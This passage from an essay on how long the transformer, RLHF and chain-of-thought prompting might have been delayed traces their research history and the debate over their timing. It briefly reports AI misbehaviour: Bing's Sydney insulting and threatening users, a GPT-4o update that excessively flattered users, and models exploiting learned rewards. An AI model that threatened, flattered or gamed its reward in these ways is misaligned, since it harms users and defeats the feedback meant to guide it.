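One way to estimate the lag is to use the time between Bahdanau's paper, which made attention public in September 2014, and the transformer. One team found the transformer after 33 months. If discoveries happen at a constant rate, the best guess from that single discovery is that a second team would have needed another 33 months.

But the rate was probably rising. Three of the four near misses in the table appeared in the year before the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues also name three convolutional systems built to reduce step-by-step computation, one of their own main aims. Translation had shared test sets, so any team that seriously tried self-attention would quickly have seen whether it helped. By 2017 many more people were working on neural networks for language than in 2014, and they had better GPUs.

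There are also reasons to expect a long wait. Gehring's team had just used convolutions to beat the recurrent systems, and teams usually try to improve a method that is working. Self-attention seemed to require a lot of computation for long texts. A first attempt might also have failed because of unscaled dot products or a badly chosen training schedule, and the researchers might then have concluded that recurrence was necessary.

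This suggests that the attention-only architecture would have arrived about eighteen months later, with a range of six months to three years. Six months is roughly what a team like Gehring's would have needed to try the substitution, tune it and write it up. Three years is a little longer than attention had been public when the transformer appeared. These figures are judgements and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

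The estimate also depends on what we imagine removing. If Uszkoreit had failed to interest his colleagues in 2017, others could still have got the idea from the 2016 paper. If he had left the field in 2015, that paper might not have been written either, and a wait of two or three years becomes more plausible. The wait also depends on how narrowly we define the transformer. A network that mixed self-attention with convolutions could have appeared within a year. The exact design, with its sine-based position markers and eight attention heads, might never have appeared, but those details mattered little. When Vaswani and colleagues let the network learn its own position markers, the results were nearly identical.

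### What a delay would have cost

Researchers measure the value of a new design by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old design would need to perform equally well. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this gain for the transformer using published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and date, with an added term for whether it was a transformer. They estimated a gain of 7.2 times, with a 95% range from 3.3 to 45.7, which they equated to nearly two years of progress in training methods.

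In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models to compare transformers with LSTMs, the most popular kind of recurrent network before 2017. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating this trend gave an advantage of about 77-fold at the compute leading models used in 2017, and 352-fold at the compute they used in 2023.

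The larger figures should be treated with caution because none of the models in the experiment had more than 29 million parameters, and the 2023 estimate assumes over a million times as much compute as the low end of the fitted trend. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier research on how best to scale up LSTMs, and they accept that better settings might narrow the gap. They describe their 2017 figure as slightly above a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, but Ho and colleagues were quoting an older study that compared the transformer with a 2014 translation system without attention. The 60-fold gain therefore includes improvements made between that system and the transformer.

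Both studies also count only arithmetic operations. A recurrent network leaves much of a GPU idle because each step needs the result of the one before, so these figures understate the time and money it would have required.

We can convert the gains into time, because the compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, developers would need 17 months to match a 7.2-fold gain and about three years to match a 77-fold gain. These are estimates of how far behind a field would be if it never found the transformer. A field that found it eighteen months late could have used it from then on, so it would probably have lost no more than about eighteen months.

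Without the transformer, many translation teams would have moved to convolutions, so the field would probably have lost less than a comparison with LSTMs suggests. Gehring's convolutional English–German model used about 2.9 times as much training compute as the smaller transformer and scored two BLEU points lower. About nine months of growth in training budgets would cover the difference in compute, and matching the score would take somewhat longer. Nobody knows whether the gap between convolutions and transformers would have widened with scale as it did for LSTMs. If it had, a delay that lasted into the period of GPT-3 would have set the field back far more than the same delay in 2018, when models were small.

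The wait could also have been longer because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design whose advantage appears mainly in large models is hard to recognise in small experiments. A university group with two GPUs might have tried an attention-only network, seen a modest improvement and moved on. This was less likely in translation, where the transformer was clearly better on a single machine with eight GPUs.

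### Whether another design could have become the standard

An eighteen-month gap would also have given competing designs time to become established. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, even when they are no better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of her examples. Researchers had the main methods for training them by the 1980s, but deep networks became dominant only after people began running them on GPUs.

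The transformer paper has a minor example of the same thing. Bahdanau's version of attention scored words with a small neural network, while Vaswani and colleagues used dot products. They note that the two require similar amounts of computation in theory, and that Bahdanau's version did better with long vectors unless the dot products were scaled. They chose dot products because existing matrix multiplication code made them much faster in practice.

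A determinist can use Hooker's argument too. If GPUs favour designs that do a lot of matrix multiplication in parallel, different inventors would have ended up with similar networks because they all used the same chips. This probably explains why recurrent networks lost, but not why attention beat convolutions, which also run well on GPUs. In 2019 a group at Facebook that included some of Gehring's co-authors built a translation system with an improved kind of convolution. It scored 29.7 BLEU on the same English–German test, above the original transformer's 28.4. But by then transformers had become the usual starting point for language models, and programmers and chip designers were optimising for them. The 2019 system also borrowed much of its layout from the transformer, so it only partly shows what convolutions would have achieved without it.

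More recent competitors use a fixed-size memory again. A state-space model, such as Mamba from December 2023, updates a summary of constant size as it processes text, like a recurrent network, but its developers found ways to train it in parallel. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length. Such models have mostly entered large-scale use as hybrids with attention layers. IBM's Granite 4.0, from October 2025, includes versions with nine state-space layers for every attention layer. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, three layers in four use a fixed-size memory called Gated DeltaNet, and Alibaba kept this mixture in Qwen3.5 in February 2026.

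Gated DeltaNet descends from the fast weights of the 1990s. Schlag and colleagues had proposed a way to keep the fixed-size table from filling up. Before writing a new value, the network looks up the value the table already returns for that key and corrects the difference, instead of adding the new value on top. An idea that had lost to softmax attention returned, in leading open models, about 34 years after Schmidhuber's first version.

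The Chinese company MiniMax built its early 2025 models mostly from a form of attention that omits softmax and needs less computation, but it returned to full attention in October 2025. It reported that the lighter form did worse on complicated reasoning and that, as Hooker would predict, the supporting software was less mature. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell how much those models depend on ordinary attention.

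These hybrids show that most of a good language model's layers can be something other than softmax attention, but they all come from people who already knew the transformer, so they can't show what the field would have built without it. If a convolutional or recurrent design with a few attention layers had arrived first, it could plausibly have remained the standard for years. A standard with no attention at all is much less likely. A fixed-size summary of a long text has to discard or blur some of it, and developers of these hybrids still keep some attention layers, which can look up an earlier word exactly.

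## How long reinforcement learning from human feedback would have waited

A transformer that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages continue that way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model further to give answers people like. By 2012, several groups had already trained programs using people's preferences. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind made this work with deep neural networks, and in September 2019 two separate groups published versions for text. But OpenAI was the first to turn RLHF into a general method for training language models. People who followed that work closely disagree about whether anyone else would soon have done the same.

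### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn a higher score, called the reward. In a video game, the reward can be the points. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary of an article, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from choices like these.

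1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. People do this thousands of times.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts which one people will pick.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it originally wrote.

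The usual formula for step 2 is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) notes that chess ratings work in a similar way. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. For each comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the chance that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. Training minimizes the total loss. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, in which case training changes the scores more.

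For step 3, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave each answer y an adjusted reward:

R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))

Here ρ(y) is the chance that the original model would write y, π(y) is the chance that the model in training would write it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people have compared. Without the penalty, training can produce strange text that scores highly but no reader would want. Ziegler's team also relied on it to keep the writing coherent and on topic, because in some tasks people were asked only about style.

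Suppose the original model writes answer A 10% of the time and answer B 90% of the time, and their scores are still 2 for A and 1 for B. Training that maximises the average of R multiplies the original odds of A against B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

| β | Chance of answer A after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |

With β at 0.5, both answers have an adjusted reward of about 1.25, so the model gains nothing by moving further towards A.

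### Learning from preferences before 2017

In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval, and the program learns to predict those signals. Two more groups presented related methods at a single conference in September 2011, so neither could have worked from the other's published paper. Riad Akrour and colleagues in France had an expert compare whole runs of a robot's behaviour, while a German group that included Johannes Fürnkranz took its preferences from simulations. A year later, researchers in Oregon proposed comparing short clips instead of whole runs, though they tested this only with artificial feedback.

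Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of asking for feedback is close to the Oregon group's. They added scale, using deep networks in their 2017 project to control simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to play Atari games. Akrour's tasks had at most four degrees of freedom and relied on features chosen by hand.

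Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons on Atari games, the program never got past the first level of Q*bert, but it did better than the standard algorithm in the racing game Enduro, because people rewarded it for getting closer to the cars ahead. It also learned a backflip, for which nobody had a reward formula, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

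These results changed what researchers thought was affordable. Paul Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train on expensive human judgements. The 2017 paper put the labour for an Atari game at about $36 and the computing at about $25. Anyone who already knew Akrour's method could have run the same test, but only if they had thought it worth trying.

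In September 2017, three months after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, another group, which included Peter Stone, published Deep TAMER, which used a deep network to learn the Atari game Bowling from about 15 minutes of live human feedback. The gap is so short that their project was probably under way before June. Deep TAMER is only a partial substitute for the earlier paper, because it picked the action with the highest predicted approval and did not run reinforcement learning on a learned reward.

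### The slow start with language

Christiano's post also describes how the work reached language models. In mid-2017, before Google published the transformer, Alec Radford helped Christiano build a prototype with recurrent LSTM networks. It didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then, was more convinced that language was the right domain, and started a larger team in 2018. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, an estimate he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic. The team finished its first project in 2019, after building much of the software for large language models alongside OpenAI's work on GPT-2.

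So people at a well-funded laboratory who already had the idea took more than two years to apply it to a good language model. The post gives no reason for the prototype's disappointing results. The most likely reason is the weakness of LSTMs, since reinforcement learning can reinforce a good answer only if the model sometimes writes one. If so, a rival who had thought of RLHF for language in 2018 would have lost little by starting a year late.

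Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to continue stories in a more cheerful or more descriptive style, and people preferred the results to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Summarization worked less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, possibly because they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences. When labellers and researchers each chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, they agreed only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

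A rival reading this paper in 2019 might reasonably have waited for better results. Those came in September 2020, when Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI published a follow-up study on summarizing Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from its smaller RLHF model to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, which was trained to follow general instructions, first on answers written by people and then with RLHF. Labellers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

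### Work on text outside OpenAI

At least three academic groups were working on similar methods at the time. In May 2018, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, mostly at Heidelberg University, published *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They collected judgements of 800 translations, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a translation system by reinforcement learning. The system's BLEU score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with five-point ratings and to 27.8 with paired comparisons.

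Heidelberg researchers who trained a translation system on human feedback cite Christiano's 2017 paper, and they followed it for the version that learned from paired comparisons. The version that learned from ratings worked better, used ordinary regression and drew much less on the paper. The group had been training translation systems on simulated feedback since 2016. It had also tried to learn from 148,000 star ratings on a shopping site, but this failed because the ratings were too unreliable. The researchers would probably have tried careful human ratings next whatever OpenAI did.

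A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt built on that research. *APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) learned a ranking of possible summaries from a user's comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to search for the best one. It selected sentences from the source documents rather than writing new text, and the whole system ran on a desktop PC with 8 gigabytes of memory. In June 2019, the group replaced its simple learning method with neural networks in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019).

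The nearest thing to a multiple discovery came from the same university. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues trained a reward model on people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train summarisers by reinforcement learning. Their paper appeared about two weeks before Ziegler and colleagues' paper, which describes it as concurrent work. In a small test on 20 articles, readers rated the summary from the system with the learned reward higher for 75% of the articles, and the summary from a system trained on a standard word-overlap score higher for 15%.

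Both teams therefore reached human-trained rewards for summaries without the other's paper. It is less clear whether the Darmstadt team also did so without Christiano's 2017 paper. Böhm and colleagues don't cite it, but three of them had cited it a year earlier in *APRIL*, as an example of a method for Atari games. The Bradley–Terry model was standard in their field, and their summarization paper follows naturally from their earlier work. They probably didn't need the 2017 paper, but it may have encouraged them.

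In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that asking people to press a button for each judgement does not scale. They instead rewarded a chatbot for signs that the user was satisfied, such as positive sentiment and longer conversations. They also penalised it for drifting from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI credit this paper and an earlier one by Jaques for the penalty they used, so one of the main parts of OpenAI's method came from outside the company.

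| Project | Task | Human feedback | Learned reward | Drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues, May 2018 | Translation | Ratings and comparisons | Yes | No |
| Gao and colleagues, August 2018 | Summaries | Comparisons | Yes, as a ranking | No |
| Jaques and colleagues, July 2019 | Chat | Users' reactions | No | Yes |
| Böhm and colleagues, September 2019 | Summaries | Ratings | Yes | No |
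| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | Stories and summaries | Comparisons | Yes | Yes |

Combining the learned reward from Darmstadt with the penalty from MIT, and applying both to GPT-2, would have produced most of what OpenAI published. Böhm and colleagues even suggested trying their idea on translation and dialogue. But the academic groups worked with much smaller systems, and few people joined them. As late as November 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) called learning from real-world human feedback "scarcely researched". Perhaps a few dozen people were working on the problem, so it barely met Merton's condition about the number of investigators.

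### Would another company have built it?

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* to defend his earlier work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. Commenters, mainly Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, argued over how much later RLHF would have arrived without that work.

Christiano wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". His group started before the method had much commercial value, and he thought others would have developed it once it did. His main example was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, moved to language models after GPT-3's success, and in Christiano's opinion would have done RLHF or something equally good. Schulman is a strong candidate because he had led the development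 of the algorithms that the 2017 paper used for robotics and the 2019 paper used for text.

But Schulman worked at OpenAI alongside the people who had already done it. He is therefore a plausible replacement for Christiano, but his case is little evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. Habryka also doubted that Schulman would have been willing, arguing that he cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had made a forceful case that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano replied that Schulman wanted to make useful things.

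Habryka's main argument was that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had its own RLHF pipeline when ChatGPT came out, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Habryka put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which strengthens the argument. DeepMind is a partial exception because it had used RLHF in its chatbot Sparrow by September 2022. But Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, was one of Sparrow's senior researchers, and DeepMind staff had helped write the 2017 paper, so DeepMind's work, like Anthropic's, isn't clear evidence of independent interest.

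The other companies had been able to read OpenAI's recipe since 2019 but hadn't used it. That delay shows how slowly they adopted RLHF, not how long it would have taken to appear without its originators. It's still informative, because a company that doesn't copy a published method was probably not about to invent it. Christiano can reply that they had no reason to hurry. After ChatGPT, Meta needed less than eight months to release Llama 2, which it had trained with RLHF on more than a million comparisons. But ChatGPT, which gave them a reason to hurry, had itself used RLHF.

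The dispute therefore depends partly on whether ChatGPT needed RLHF to succeed. Christiano thought a chatbot trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, because what mattered was a free and simple chat window on top of a model whose abilities the public hadn't noticed. In that case, the commercial rush would have begun on time without RLHF, and companies competing to improve their chatbots would soon have tried training on preferences. Habryka thought RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. If he is right, the rush would have come later without RLHF, and so would the main incentive to develop it.

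### Separate estimates for the idea and its use

Others would have found the basic idea if any one of its originators had not. Two groups presented versions of it at the same conference in 2011, two years after TAMER. Someone would probably have combined it with deep networks within a year of Christiano's paper even if nobody at OpenAI or DeepMind had tried, since Deep TAMER came only three months after that paper and the Heidelberg translation project came eleven months after it. The wait could have been longer, mainly because many people believed human feedback was too expensive.

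If Darmstadt worked independently of OpenAI, the two-week gap between them is an upper bound on how long language research would have waited for a learned reward in summarisation. By the calculation used earlier for attention, one gap of that length is compatible with a mean wait of between five days and nearly ten months. But summarisation is one narrow task. Fine-tuning a general language model also required access to such a model, a penalty for drifting too far from it, and the patience to collect tens of thousands of judgements. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, and after GPT-3 in 2020 many more people wanted to make language models follow instructions. A university group or a different team at OpenAI would probably have fine-tuned a general model on human feedback by the end of 2020.

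| Version of the idea | First done | Estimated lag | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a goal from people's preferences | By 2011 | None | 0 to 1 year |
| Doing so with deep networks | June 2017 | 9 months | 0 to 2 years |
| Fine-tuning a general language model this way | September 2019 | 1 year | 3 months to 2½ years |
| A general assistant trained this way | January 2022 | 9 months | 0 to 2 years |

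The last two figures are judgements that assume Christiano and Irving never worked on the problem but OpenAI still existed. The assistant is delayed slightly less than the first experiment because OpenAI spent part of the time between the two waiting for better models, and a team that started in 2020 could have used GPT-3 from the beginning. If we also remove everyone who learned the method at OpenAI, including Anthropic's founders, the assistant might have arrived two or three years late, since no other large company had shown much interest by November 2022.

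### What a later version would have looked like

A company that wanted a helpful chatbot in 2022 and had never heard of RLHF would most likely have used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers written by people. Google had already gone a little further with LaMDA, a chatbot it described in January 2022. It trained LaMDA to predict human ratings of quality and safety, and used the predictions to filter possible replies, without reinforcement learning.

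Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison of training with and without full RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that reviewers had rated highest, and used full RLHF for text-davinci-003, which it released days before ChatGPT. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano called the improvement real but modest. Another commenter had run small Turing tests on the older model with poor results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on its first day. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have trained the newer model on different data.

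Stronger support for the supervised alternative came in May 2023, when researchers at Meta fine-tuned a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Evaluators rated its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases. LIMA's base model was newer, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but it shows that a product team could have got good results with well-chosen examples.

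Imitation may be less effective at preventing bad answers. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened users. Habryka, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had used only supervised training, took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. Another commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that LaMDA and text-davinci-002 did not, so Microsoft may just have trained it badly. A third suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent its worst ones. That seems plausible, because comparisons directly teach a model how bad the alternatives are, while examples of good answers don't. If so, companies that wanted to avoid embarrassment would have had a reason to start collecting comparisons or ratings.

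They might not have used reinforcement learning on them. In May 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that, after ideal RLHF training, the difference between two answers' scores is

r(A) − r(B) = β log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − β log(π(B)/ρ(B))

In the earlier example with β at 0.5, the probability of answer A rose from 10% to 45% and that of answer B fell from 90% to 55%. The right-hand side is 0.5 × log(4.5) − 0.5 × log(0.61), which comes to 1, the original difference between the scores. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the scores and adjusts the language model until it predicts people's choices. The method is simpler to run than RLHF, and someone could have found it before RLHF. But its inventors derived it from the RLHF objective,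 so we can't infer from its arrival in 2023 when it would have appeared without RLHF.

A late starter could also have skipped most of the human labelling. In December 2022 Anthropic described a method in which a language model compares answers according to written principles. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) gives an example prompt, which shows the model a conversation and two possible responses and tells it to reply only with A or B. The resulting data look just like a human labeller's. But the method needs a capable model, so it wasn't a realistic option in 2019. Christiano mentions in the 2023 discussion that his group considered this at the time and expected that later models might predict people's judgements well enough to make new labels unnecessary.

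The feedback could also have come from users instead of paid labellers, as Jaques and colleagues proposed. This would have suited companies with millions of customers, but it might have made chatbots more flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o praise users excessively, and said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. If a social media company had developed preference training first, to make conversations longer, such flattery could have been the norm from the start.

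For tasks with checkable answers, developers now often use verifiable rewards. The model earns a reward if its solution to a maths problem is correct or its program passes tests, so no reward model is necessary. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on this method to train DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, although the last stage of training still used a reward model trained on preferences to make the answers helpful and harmless. Verifiable rewards could plausibly have come before RLHF, since programs had been learning games from the final score for decades. But they can't measure whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so they would have left the problem that RLHF addressed unsolved.

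Developers in 2026 combine these methods. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, follows a typical open recipe. It was trained on supervised examples, then with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning, where the rewards came mostly from automatic checks and a language model judged open-ended chat. Such recipes often drop the drift penalty from the last stage, because a correct answer key is harder to exploit than a learned reward. The largest American companies haven't disclosed how much of their training still depends on people choosing between two answers.

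## How long chain-of-thought prompting would have waited

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a large language model to show its working, so it needs only the model and a text box, whereas RLHF needed thousands of human judgements and a second network. Players of a computer game discovered the method in July 2020, about five weeks after OpenAI began to give outsiders access to GPT-3. The Google paper that named it came eighteen months later, and people disagree about why the paper took so long.

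### Why written steps help

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the method with a prompt that contains a solved problem followed by a new one. In the standard version, the solved problem comes with only its answer. In the chain-of-thought version, it comes with the working as well, and the model copies that format. In shortened form:

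| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solved problem: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have? | 11 | 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11 |
| New problem: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many does it have? | Model writes 27 | Model writes 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9 |

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next word, however hard the question is. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that this is partly why language models fail at long sums. A model that writes out its steps before answering gets another pass through its layers for every word and can use attention to look up results it has already written. Writing a result down also turns it into a definite number, which should keep small errors from building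 up.

The writer Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, explains the benefit with some simple arithmetic. If a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, the chance of a correct answer is

pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a five-step problem about 59% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. For twenty steps, the figures are 12% and 82%. Writing a step down makes it a smaller and more specific task, which raises the chance of getting it right. A weak model may still get each step right only half the time, and then it completes five steps 3% of the time, with or without good formatting. Multiplying the step probabilities is too pessimistic for models that notice and correct their own mistakes.

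Wei and colleagues tested other explanations. In one test, they prompted models to write a row of dots before the answer, as long as the equation the problem required. In another, they put the reasoning after the answer. Neither did much better than a standard prompt on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI had published in October 2021. So for these models, the extra words had to contain useful steps and come before the answer.

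### The discoveries from 2017 to 2022

Wei and colleagues credit Wang Ling and three co-authors with the first use of worked solutions in ordinary language. In 2017 Ling's team trained a model from scratch on about 100,000 algebra problems with written explanations. Supplying the explanations was expensive. GPT-3 removed that expense because it could pick up a format from its prompt.

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model generates the story, and its best version, Dragon, ran on GPT-3. According to Gwern, players found in July 2020 that Dragon failed at simple multiplication but could often manage it if a character in the story talked through the problem step by step. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists several of the original posts. In one thread on the anonymous message board 4chan, players got the model to reason by talking to Holo the Wise Wolf, a character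 from a Japanese novel series. A user called kleptid posted about the method on 17 July. Also in 2020, a user called blixt recommended having GPT-3 add an internal monologue in parentheses, and another, Brockman, reported a score of 69% on a test of word meanings.

Gwern says EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models, later rediscovered the method. In February 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published a prompt that asked GPT-3 to split a problem into steps, but they didn't measure how well it worked across a range of tasks.

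In November 2021 Nye and colleagues, at MIT and Google, called the written steps a scratchpad. They mostly trained models to use one. For addition, they trained models with up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits, with the carries written out. Above a certain size the models learned to add, and they got some sums of nine and ten digits right. Models trained without the scratchpad failed at every size. On real Python programs, the scratchpad helped only when the researchers added more training data. After training on a few hundred tasks, a model with a scratchpad predicted the output of 5% of programs, compared with 10% for one that answered directly. After the researchers added 17,000 programs that the model had written itself, it predicted 17% with a scratchpad and 5% without.

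Nye and colleagues also tried the scratchpad without training the model to use it. They showed a model with 137 billion parameters four worked examples and asked it to evaluate polynomials. It got 20% right when it wrote out its working, compared with 9% when it didn't. This was essentially chain-of-thought prompting, two months before the paper that named it.

For that paper, Wei's team at Google wrote eight solved problems by hand and used them on four of its five sets of maths problems, again without training anything. The most striking result came in a later revision, where PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google announced in April 2022, rose from 18% to 57% on GSM8K. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, give 58% with a calculator to do the sums. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 trained on many such problems, with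 a second model to check its solutions. The exact wording of the examples mattered little, since versions of the steps written by two other members of the team also clearly beat a standard prompt.

In May 2022 Kojima, Gu and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google removed the examples altogether in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. This raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier maths problems. On GSM8K the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%, compared with 48.7% when the prompt included eight worked examples. The team also compared sixteen sentences on MultiArith, where "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%. Reynolds and McDonell's request to split the problem into steps scored 72.2%, so they had come very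 close to the best prompt fifteen months earlier.

These discoveries were less independent than they look from their dates. Wei and colleagues cite Ling's work, the scratchpad paper and, for a different point, Reynolds and McDonell. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both Google papers, Wei's and the scratchpad paper, and Wei's team thanks four of his scratchpad co-authors for helpful discussions. Kojima's team set out to simplify Wei's method. Because scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting were not independent discoveries, the two-month gap between them can't serve as an upper bound on the lag.

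The link between the players and Google is doubtful. The journalist Alex Reisner says the industry is "just copying a trick" from 4chan, in a summary of *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'*, an April 2026 article for The Atlantic. The players came first, but Nye and colleagues cite neither them nor Ling, and their paper grew out of earlier Google work on whether models can predict what a program will do. Someone at Google may well have heard about the trick, since GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely, but the scratchpad is a natural next step from that earlier work.

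### Why it took eighteen months to catch on

AI safety researchers later argued online about this delay. One side said it had slowed the whole field, because the method had stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon and companies began to build on it only once it was public. Without the delay, they argued, better models would have impressed customers and investors sooner. The other side answered that chain-of-thought prompting became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it. They said that anyone would try it on a maths problem, that AI companies had already discussed it many times, and that the delay had almost no effect.

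The model sizes are evidence against the simplest form of the second explanation. Wei and colleagues found that the method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than with a standard prompt. Gwern puts the threshold at about 80 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion, so it was large enough from the start. Kojima and colleagues confirmed this by testing the original GPT-3 as well as OpenAI's newer versions. The original's accuracy also rose sharply at the largest size. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak takes the episode as a warning that a company may not be able to tell before release what a model can do.

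A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. The method worked in 2020, but it didn't yet make models good at maths. Google's 2021 model LaMDA, which had 137 billion parameters, solved only about 14% of GSM8K problems even when it wrote out its steps. A researcher who saw that score might have considered the method a curiosity. PaLM's 57% was much harder to ignore because it beat a system that OpenAI had trained specially for the task.

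Access to large models also mattered. OpenAI had a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, and most academics worked with models far too small for the method to work. Google researchers published work with a 137-billion-parameter model in August 2021, and scratchpads followed about three months later. The GPT-3 users had needed about five weeks. In both cases people found the method soon after they got a large enough model, so much of the eighteen months was the time such models took to reach researchers who would publish.

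The method was not quite as obvious as the second side believed, though. Wei and colleagues name several groups that had models explain their answers after giving them, which removes the benefit on hard maths problems. Those groups wanted explanations and had no particular reason to expect that putting the explanation first would improve the answers.

Gwern wrote about the players' discovery on a popular page about GPT-3, so the first side was wrong to believe it went unnoticed. But a few screenshots of a wolf goddess character doing arithmetic could have been lucky samples, and they didn't show how often the trick failed. Wei's team reported scores on standard tests, comparisons between models of different sizes, and experiments that ruled out simpler explanations. A company could have done the same in the autumn of 2020 with a few days of work, if anyone there had taken the posts seriously.

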